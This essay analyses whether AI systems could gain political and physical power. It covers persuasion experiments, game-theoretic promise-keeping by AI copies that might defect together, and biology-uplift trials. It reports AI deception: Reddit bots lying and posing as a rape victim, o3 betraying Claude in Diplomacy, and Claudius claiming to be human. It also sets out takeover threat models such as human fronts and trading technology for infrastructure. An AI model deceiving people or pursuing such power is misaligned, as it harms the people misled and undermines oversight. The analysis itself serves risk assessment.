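On the other hand, the experiments may understate what an unscrupulous system could do. Linch describes a covert study in which Zurich researchers had AI accounts argue with real users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The forum's members had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts again didn't have to win their attention, but the members weren't being paid and thought they were talking to one another.

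Hackenburg and colleagues list several limitations of their study. All the conversations were in text, and people may do better or worse when they can speak or meet. The persuaders and their partners were strangers, so the results may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. They also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested. These people can often offer something besides arguments, such as a discount, a concession or a vote.

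## Trust, reputation and office in politics

A senator who offers her vote in return for a new bridge must have a vote, and her colleagues must believe she will cast it as promised. Much of politics consists of exchanges like this. They require both skill and an endowment called standing, which is the trust, reputation and recognised position that make others act on someone's word.

| What politicians do | Skill it takes | Standing it takes |
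|---|---|---|
| Make promises | Knowing what the other side wants and what one can deliver | A record of keeping promises, and something to lose by breaking one |
| Build coalitions | Counting votes and finding terms that enough people accept | Allies who answer the phone and expect the deal to hold |
| Trade favours | Judging what a favour is worth and who owes one | Favours to give, and a future in which to return them |
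| Hold office | Using rules, staff and timing well | The legal right to sign, appoint and command |
| Answer for decisions | Explaining and defending a record | Being someone whom voters, courts or a party can punish |

People are willing to trust a minister partly because they can remove her from office, so the last row describes an asset as well as a burden.

### Why anyone keeps a promise

Game theorists explain promise-keeping with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two legislators can each support the other's bills or take the other's support and give nothing back. If both help, each gets *R*, the reward. If one cheats while the other helps, the cheat gets *T*, the temptation, and the helper gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. If both cheat, each gets *P*, the punishment. Because *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, a legislator in a single meeting does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

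Meeting again changes this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a legislator puts on the next round compared with the present one. Suppose that each will help until the other cheats, and then never help again. Helping forever is worth

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* ÷ (1 − δ)

while cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth

*T* + δ*P* ÷ (1 − δ)

Helping is at least as good as cheating when

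δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A legislator with δ = 0.9 gets 30 from helping and 14 from cheating. With δ = 0.3, she gets about 4.3 from helping and 5.4 from cheating, so she cheats.

The weight δ is patience multiplied by the chance of meeting again. If she values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, and there is a 60% chance that both of them will still be in office, δ is 0.54 and the deal just holds. If the chance is 50%, δ is 0.45 and the deal fails, which is one reason colleagues discount the promises of a politician who is about to retire. Permanent retaliation is the harshest response in the model, so if people forgive after a while, as they often do in politics, a deal needs a higher δ to hold.

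### When one party can be copied or shut down

An AI's developer can shut it down, or retrain it to have different aims, before a favour comes due. With the same 90% patience, a deal holds only if both sides see at least a 56% chance that the AI will still be around, with the same aims and the same power to reward or punish. The AI's partner, as well as the AI, is tempted to break the deal, because people have less reason to return a favour to someone who will soon be gone.

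Copying has a less obvious effect. Suppose that *N* copies of an AI deal with *N* different people, who all stop cooperating as soon as one copy cheats. Cheating one person still gains *T* − *R*, but it now costs *R* − *P* in each of *N* relationships in every later round. The threshold falls to

(*T* − *R*) ÷ ((*T* − *R*) + *N*(*R* − *P*))

which for ten copies and the payoffs above is 2 ÷ 22, or about 0.09. An AI that trades under one name therefore has a strong reason not to cheat anyone on the side. But if all ten copies cheat in the same round, they make ten times the gain, and the threshold goes back to 0.5. This is close to the case Shulman described to Patel, in which AI systems wait for an opportunity and then all act at once. Years of honest dealing by every copy would be weak evidence about whether they would turn together.

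All this assumes that people know which AI they are dealing with. If a copy that cheats can come back under a new name, its victims can't punish it, and everyone has a reason to distrust newcomers, including honest ones.

Punishment may also fail for a reason Shulman gives in discussing nuclear deterrence. Training constantly creates and destroys instances of an AI, so the goals it produces probably don't include the survival of any one instance. Switching off a copy that broke its word might then have no deterrent effect. But an AI whose successors share its goals has a reason to protect their reputation, much as a party has a reason to honour its retiring leader's promises. Such an AI could have a longer time horizon than a politician in her last term. To rely on this, its partners would have to believe that retraining won't change its goals, which nobody can yet check reliably.

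### Bargaining skill in games

Language models already play games like this one. In 2025 Elif Akata and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and acted much like the permanent retaliator in the model, refusing to cooperate again after a single defection. It did worse in a game where it makes sense for players to take turns getting their way, which is roughly what trading favours requires. The same year, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which any round might be the last. When each round had a three-in-four chance of ending the match, which puts δ well below 0.5, Google's Gemini models mostly defected, in line with the formula. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did worse as a result.

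The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players negotiate in private, and no agreement is binding. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against people and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. A later analysis found that it won mainly through tactics and that people were still better at deception and persuasion. In 2025 the media company Every had general-purpose models play one another, and OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by lying. In one game o3 got Claude Opus 4 to abandon an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then betrayed Claude.

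Other work suggests that models can both manage and exploit a reputation. In Payne's 2026 simulations of nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, then went further than announced as they rose. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. But their simulation treated a deal as done once the agents agreed to it, so neither side had to trust the other to deliver.

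These are good results for the skill column of the table, but they provide almost no evidence about the other column, because a game gives every player a position before the first move. Whoever plays France in Diplomacy, for example, starts with armies and an undisputed right to command them.

### When people know they are dealing with an AI

Nobody hands out positions like that in real politics, and people might distrust an AI because it is an AI. But labeling a message as AI-written doesn't appear to make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing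 about the author. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Messages with the AI label moved it about one point less than those with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance, although older readers did respond worse to the AI label. Few people hold strong views on these policies, which made readers easier to persuade.

People may not need a label to know that a chatbot is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group realised that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.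 Their support rose by only 6.3 points. The chatbot's motive seems to have reduced its persuasiveness more than its being a machine did, though the third group learned several things at once and the experiment can't separate their effects. An AI that people knew to be hostile would presumably be even less persuasive.

Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which readers rated identical arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, especially compared with a human expert. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured how far opinions moved, which such ratings don't reliably predict.

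The penalty is clearer for sympathy. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 people. They labelled AI-written replies to people's emotional situations as written by either a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Ratings fell even when people only suspected that the human had used AI.

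Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human's reply and an AI's. In the first three of their four studies, participants chose the human's reply 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead in ratings shrank from more than 0.8 points to about 0.2 on a seven-point scale when the human replies came from a selected set, some written by trained crisis responders. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, describes the same paradox. A politician who wins loyalty by seeming to care would have an advantage over an AI here, but participants still chose the AI about four times in ten.

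AI advisers also seem to gain trust easily. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people reasoning questions, then had them discuss five with an adviser. In one experiment, people followed the advice of AI advisers 83% of the time and of human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. The human advisers were other participants, not experts.

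The reputation model depends on people noticing when someone cheats them. In these experiments, participants who saw the right answer after each conversation followed a reliable AI 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the AI 48% of the time when it had always been wrong and 38% of the time when it had always been right. People rarely get such feedback on political advice, so an AI could keep a good reputation in politics that it hadn't earned.

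### A text from a friend

Standing has a much larger effect when the recipient knows the sender. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, users of an app called Outvote selected friends to remind to vote, and the app skipped a few of them at random. Schein, Vafa and colleagues estimate in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* that a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% range from 1.2 to 15.3. About 98% of the messages used the app's default wording or something very close to it, so the senders' writing skill can't explain the result.

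Political text messages in general raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the same election, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. Even the bottom of the range for friends is nearly five times as large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies covered different people and the app's users chose whom to text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the research on friends to support their caveat about persuaders the listener already knows. An AI can write a better message than "Don't forget to vote this Tuesday!", but the message would still come from a stranger.

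### Borrowing or inventing standing

An AI could hide what it is and earn trust under an invented name. The attacker who won the trust of the volunteer behind xz Utils worked entirely online, using the name Jia Tan, and began contributing useful work to the project in late 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained about delays and pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted maintainer and in early 2024 released a version with a backdoor, a secret way into computers that ran it. Within weeks, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on his machine had become slightly slow, and he discovered the backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

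Patience and competent work were enough to earn trust, even though nobody had seen the contributor's face or verified their past. An AI could try the same thing under many names at once. But volunteer software projects are unusually willing to judge strangers by their work. A party choosing a candidate wants to meet her, and journalists will look for people who went to school with her. Someone who earns standing under a false name also loses it when the deception is discovered.

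A human front would give an AI the public face it lacks. Patel imagined an AI posing as the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicates, to get a server farm. In politics, a more useful front would be an elected official who does whatever the AI suggests. She would add her office and history to the AI's skill. But the authority would be hers, so she could stop listening once she had won, and the AI couldn't take her to court. It would need continuing leverage over her, such as knowledge of a secret or help she still wanted.

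She would also risk losing trust by relying on an AI. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The university's *Being honest about using AI* reports that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use than when the user admits it.

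An AI could also reduce the need for trust by making the kind of offer Shulman described, in which a government gets technology whose benefits it can verify at once and in return provides infrastructure that the AI controls. If the AI delivers first, the government doesn't have to believe any promise, but the AI has to trust the government not to keep the technology and build nothing. The two sides can solve this by trading in small steps, with each delivery made in return for the previous one, as long as both can still retaliate.

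Eventually people can't enforce the AI's promises, because once it has enough infrastructure of its own, their retaliation no longer harms it. In the formula, *P* rises until it equals *R*, the threshold becomes 1, and no level of patience below 1 keeps the AI to its word. Immediate benefits can start a relationship without securing the most important promise, that the AI will treat people well. Shulman conceded that people would find it difficult to know whether that promise was true. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept the bargain. Shulman replied that each government might fear that another would accept first, which is a reason to sign even without trust.

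### AI ministers and candidates

A government can also give an AI a title. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Diella began as a chatbot at the state's information agency, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation, so legal authority stayed with a person.

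In a later speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said Diella would give officials access to a virtual file on each business and oversee steps such as writing specifications and assessing bids. Work on the new system was about to start, and the agency's summary says that humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister hoped to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella has introduced the reform in a video message. None of these accounts mentions a contract that Diella awarded.

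By September 2026 the agency that built Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. If that is right, officials were using an AI to appear honest, which is the reverse of an AI using a human as a front.

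AI candidates have had even less power. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve" and promised to let a chatbot and its users guide his votes in Parliament. He got 179 votes. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same year and said a chatbot called VIC would make all his decisions. He got about 3% of the vote. OpenAI said during the campaign that it had acted against the bot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, which shows how easily a company can interfere with such a candidate. Both men would probably have lost with any adviser, so their results are poor evidence of how voters would treat a serious AI candidate.

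### Does standing stay scarce?

Some people expect standing to keep limiting AI in politics, however skilled it becomes. Laws generally reserve office for people, and legislators have little reason to change that. Voters and courts want somebody to punish when things go wrong, and an AI has no career or liberty to lose. Standing may even become more valuable, because if every party can hire the same excellent AI strategist for a few pounds an hour, elections will depend more on whom people already trust.

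The opposing view is that AI doesn't need anyone to grant it standing, because people will hand over decisions without settling whether it should have any. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had an AI assistant argue against experts' recommendations on everyday decisions. Their results suggest that users are more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even when the assistant knows nothing about them. Users who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on it more without trusting it more. Politicians have begun to ask AI for advice too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asks chatbots for a second opinion, and the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an adviser in 2026. A minister who always takes such advice gives the AI much of the power of her office, even if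 the AI has no legal authority.

The first view is more convincing for an AI that has openly turned against people. It would have to build trust from nothing while everyone knew its motives, so the floor would probably overstate what it could achieve in politics. The second view fits an AI that still appears to be doing its job, as the one in Shulman's scenario does at first. Such an AI starts with whatever authority its users have given it, so a threat model should account for how much authority that is and how quickly they could take it back. Albania could dismiss Diella by decree in an afternoon, but removing a system that had run a ministry's payments for five years would take much longer.

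## Tacit knowledge in biology

An experiment can work even if nobody trusts the biologist running it, so a person's standing matters less in biology than in politics. But biologists have another reason to doubt that an AI could at least match the best human practitioners. Much of what a good experimenter knows isn't in any textbook, so an AI could read everything published about a technique and still not know how to make it work. Scholars call this unwritten know-how tacit knowledge. People can't fully put it into words, and they usually pass it on by demonstration and practice.

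### Why papers weren't enough to build a laser

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Cyclists stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling. A physicist can write this down as an equation, but most cyclists have never seen it, and learning it wouldn't help anyone ride.

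In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. A Canadian laboratory had already published its design, but the only teams that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, and some teams failed even with that help. One wire, for example, had to be short. The first builders didn't realise that its length mattered, so they didn't mention it, but people who copied the layout of a working laser got it right without knowing why.

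Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.

| Kind | Examples | What can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaid: people could explain it but haven't | The wire has to be short | Text, once somebody knows what to ask or mention |
| Bodily: held in the muscles and senses | Balancing on a bicycle; drawing up exactly the right tiny volume of liquid | Video can show the movement, but each learner has to practise |
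| Communal: held by a group whose members pick it up from one another | Cycling in a city's traffic; judging which surprising results to believe | Mostly long contact with the group, though writing carries some of it |

Unsaid knowledge is the kind a language model is most likely to acquire. A detail missing from a journal article may appear in a student's thesis, a manufacturer's manual or a complaint on a forum, and models are trained on far more of these than any biologist has read. Photographs also help, because a user can show a model a dish of cells that would be hard to describe. An AI won't get bodily knowledge from text, but it may not need any if it can use laboratory robots or hired workers. Collins has long doubted that a computer could acquire communal knowledge, because people get it by living in a society. Language models learn from what a society has written, and it isn't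 clear how much communal knowledge they can acquire that way.

### Tests on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of questions that virologists wrote about practical problems in their laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the leading model, OpenAI's o3, answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own specialties. The model beat 94% of the virologists, so about 6% did better.

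The scoring makes the gap look wider than it probably is. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it marks every one correctly. If a question has five statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get 22% of the questions right, and someone who judges 85% correctly will get 44%. So o3 may have scored twice as high as the virologists by judging only somewhat more of the statements correctly.

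AISI also tests troubleshooting, and it reported in December 2025 that the best models had overtaken experts with PhDs. Such written tests can cover unsaid knowledge but not bodily knowledge, because an examiner can only set a question if somebody can put the answer into words. Batalis (2026), a biochemist, argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to find errors planted in a published procedure isn't direct evidence that it can help a person whose experiment has failed, since that person may not know which details to report.

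Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use the models' knowledge. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models of mid-2025. AI raised their accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

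Experts had taken four of the eight tests without AI, and the beginners with AI outscored them on three. On the virology test, the beginners scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the beginners' 25.3%. Only ten beginners took the written tests, so these results may depend heavily on who they were.

The models often did better without a human partner. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of beginners with AI help. Participants also judged their own answers poorly. Those with AI were right about 45% of the time when they said they were completely sure. A threat model about beginners has to include the performance lost when they work with a model, but the floor concerns what the AI can do, so the model's own score is the relevant one.

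### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest test of whether such help carries over to physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, with the usual biology safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedures to follow and which supplies to request. They could try each task as often as they liked.

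Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that models how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
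| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people completed the core sequence with AI and five without it, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a beginner's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more people to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

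The partial results slightly favour AI. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and AI users succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners somewhat, though they may have given no benefit.

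The successes were also concentrated among a few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production. If success at virus production had then been unrelated to success at cloning, about four people across both groups would have completed the whole sequence, but nine did. Some beginners were evidently much more able or persistent than the rest, and a person determined to cause harm might be more like them than like the average participant.

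Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn physical skills best by watching someone. But those skills were easier to learn than Hong and colleagues had expected. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, and biologists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded at it without a mentor or AI.

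The results surprised most forecasters. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core sequence and 12% of those without it. Superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. The virologists' larger error could be due to chance, since there were so few of them, or people may underestimate how hard a skill is to learn once they can do it without thinking.

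Experts made forecasts about the trial, but no group of experts took part in it, so nobody knows how many trained biologists would have finished in the same 156 hours. The trial therefore measured uplift and has little bearing on whether AI matches the best biologists. As in the hacking trial, the result also depended on how well people used the AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, according to a post for METR (2026) by a coauthor of the trial.

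### Wrong advice at the computer

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues interpreted the laboratory studies as evidence that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. Two months later, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND, offered a different explanation for part of the failure in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

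They focused on molecular cloning, the one task at which the AI group did worse. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if most had failed at the bench.

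But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, and had then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a method that could work. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose carefully may also work more carefully in the lab. In the internet group, 18% completed the task without AI advice. Wrong advice is a good explanation of why AI didn't help, but it doesn't explain why the task was so hard for everyone.

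Similar models helped far more in Zhang and colleagues' study, where people with AI scored 77.8% on a task about DNA fragments and people without it scored 16.7%. Those participants could program and had a clearly defined problem. In the laboratory, people had to realise they faced a problem AI could solve and then work out what to tell it. Unlike an expert, a beginner may also be unable to recognise a bad answer.

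Models have also improved since. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions much better. A new trial could therefore show more uplift. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that only 7% of people with AI would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, but they didn't have the reanalysis.

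Models can also contribute original ideas. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. The AI group in the trial had access to GPT-5 for the last two weeks. A 79-fold gain is impressive, but by itself it doesn't show whether a first-rate biologist would have achieved as much in the same time.

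Written tests show less change in the newest models. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes the model as highly capable across SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

### Choosing the next experiment

Besides following procedures, biologists have to interpret messy results and decide what to do next. Two tests from late 2026 use real laboratory records to measure whether AI can do the same.

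OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI built it with Ligo, an enzyme design company, and the tasks include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. Older tests use images that scientists selected for publication, which may leave out failed and ambiguous results from routine work. Current models could do poorly on laboratory images, because Kelly and colleagues found that misjudged positions and miscounted objects were among the most common errors on simple picture puzzles.

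*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests an AI agent on 20 moments from drug discovery and genomics projects when a laboratory had to choose what to do next. For each one, the agent gets the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. Its answer is then compared with what the laboratory concluded and decided, on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Three other agents scored between 18% and 30%. On average, the agents met 47% of the criteria that required stating what something was, such as a measurement, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

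The agents often had the knowledge they needed. For five decisions that every agent had got wrong, Reilly and colleagues added one sentence to the task, directing Astra to evidence it already had without giving the answer. Astra then got all five right. In one of these tasks, four of the five agents had designed the best experiment but ranked it second. ARTEMIS showed a similar weakness in hacking. After the researchers gave it hints, it found the flaws it had missed.

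A supervisor often helps a student with a hint, such as telling her to look at the whole curve and not just the peak. Knowing where to look is partly knowledge that people could state but usually don't, since one sentence can pass it on. But someone has to know which hint to give, and Reilly and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote theirs. An agent working alone would have to notice the important evidence itself.

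A score of 41% doesn't show how far the agents are below human experts, because experts might also disagree with the laboratory's decision, which wasn't necessarily the best one. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solved too easily. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce more such tasks for others, so it has a reason to emphasise what AI can't yet do.

### How much protection inexperience gives

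In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge to keep dangerous biology out of reach. They say the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks or months. By the same estimate, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

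To show how common those skills are, Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international engineering biology competition. But most of these people had teachers, and a lone beginner planning an attack could hardly ask one for help.

The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants worked without teachers, and it partly supports both sides. Within eight weeks, most participants learned to pipette accurately and keep cells alive, as Jia and colleagues would expect. But only 9 of 153 completed the core sequence, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. A real attacker might have a year instead of eight weeks, but would have to obtain everything the trial provided.

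Scholars of past weapons programmes put much more weight on tacit knowledge. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that materials and written procedures were not enough for the programmes she studied, including the Soviet one. Their results depended heavily on whether managers let scientists work together and learn from one another, which secrecy often prevented. Kathleen Vogel, who later sat on the advisory board for Active Site's trial, studied how scientists had made a virus from its published sequence. She concluded that they relied on craft skills one laboratory had built up over many years.

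Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks considered. Jia and colleagues discuss laboratory techniques, while Ouagrham-Gormley studied organisations that had to turn laboratory work into usable weapons, which also takes communal knowledge. Much of the history predates online video and ready-made kits, so some steps that once required craft may no longer require it. Still, many of the people who struggled in those programmes were trained scientists with money and equipment, so basic competence can't have been enough for what they were attempting.

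The case against the barrier also relies heavily on one organisation, SecureBio. Its staff helped create the Virology Capabilities Test and run Zhang and colleagues' study, and they wrote the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge. These four works are therefore not independent confirmations, though that doesn't make their findings wrong, and the notebook evidence is specific enough for others to check.

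Whether tacit knowledge protects anyone depends on the threat model. A beginner who tries to repeat published work mainly needs practice and correct advice, and the advice has improved since 2025. Shulman's scenario, in which AI systems rival the best bioscientists and design something new, requires the judgement that the LabBench agents lacked. Such judgement is slow to acquire because cells take time to grow, and a single experiment can take weeks. A developer therefore can't give an AI practice in biology as quickly as in hacking.

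## Acting without a body

Even an AI with a great biologist's judgement would need someone or something to carry out its experiments. Some critics argue more generally that intelligence gives little power over the world to anything without a body. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave an example in a 2016 talk, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence*. Suppose the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants his cat to get into its carrier. He can study the cat and think of ways to tempt it in, but he can do nothing if it still doesn't want to go. Cegłowski argued that an AI would start out in the same position, on a server, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants".

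He thought a body might not help much either. Albert Einstein could pick up the cat, but he would be relying on his muscles, not his intellect, and he might still fail. Groups don't always do better. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus, but the birds scattered and most got away.

### Power through other people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk, wrote in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that an AI that needed to get a cat into a carrier could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. With an internet connection, it could also trade shares, rent computers, make phone calls and hire permanent staff. People are easier to influence than cats because they understand language and will work for money or act on an argument.

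Stephen Hawking had nurses and assistants who could have put a cat in a carrier for him. Prime ministers and chief executives also get most things done by asking other people. But those people cooperate because of the prime minister's authority or the wages their employer pays, so an AI would need its own way to get people to cooperate.

Karnofsky's comparison with a person working remotely avoids much of the objection, but remote workers still have bodies, so they can show a passport, open a bank account and collect a parcel. Patel raised a similar point with Shulman, saying that it takes a physical person to open a bank account. Shulman replied that an AI with stolen money could hire people electronically, including criminals, under false pretenses. Someone the AI hired could collect the parcel, but any bank account they opened would belong to them.

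### Hands, presence and legal personality

A body gives a person at least three different things, and the substitutes for them differ.

| What a body provides | Examples | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating objects | Pouring a liquid, repairing a server | Hired people, robots, automated laboratories, machinery already online |
| Being present where others meet | Walking round a shop, dining with a legislator | A representative, or cameras and a telephone |
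| Being a legal person | Signing a lease, owning a building, going to prison | A human front, or a company with human officers |

Hawking lacked almost all of the first but had the other two. He held a professorship, travelled to conferences and could own a house. An AI begins with none of the three, so Cegłowski's example understates the problem in this respect. Better robots would mainly provide the first, since a robot arm can hold a pen but its signature isn't binding on anyone.

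### Shops and cafés with an AI in charge

Since 2025 the startup Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of small businesses, with people doing the physical work. The first was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude that the staff called Claudius. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that it said it had signed contracts in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The shop became profitable with newer models and better software, according to The Decoder.

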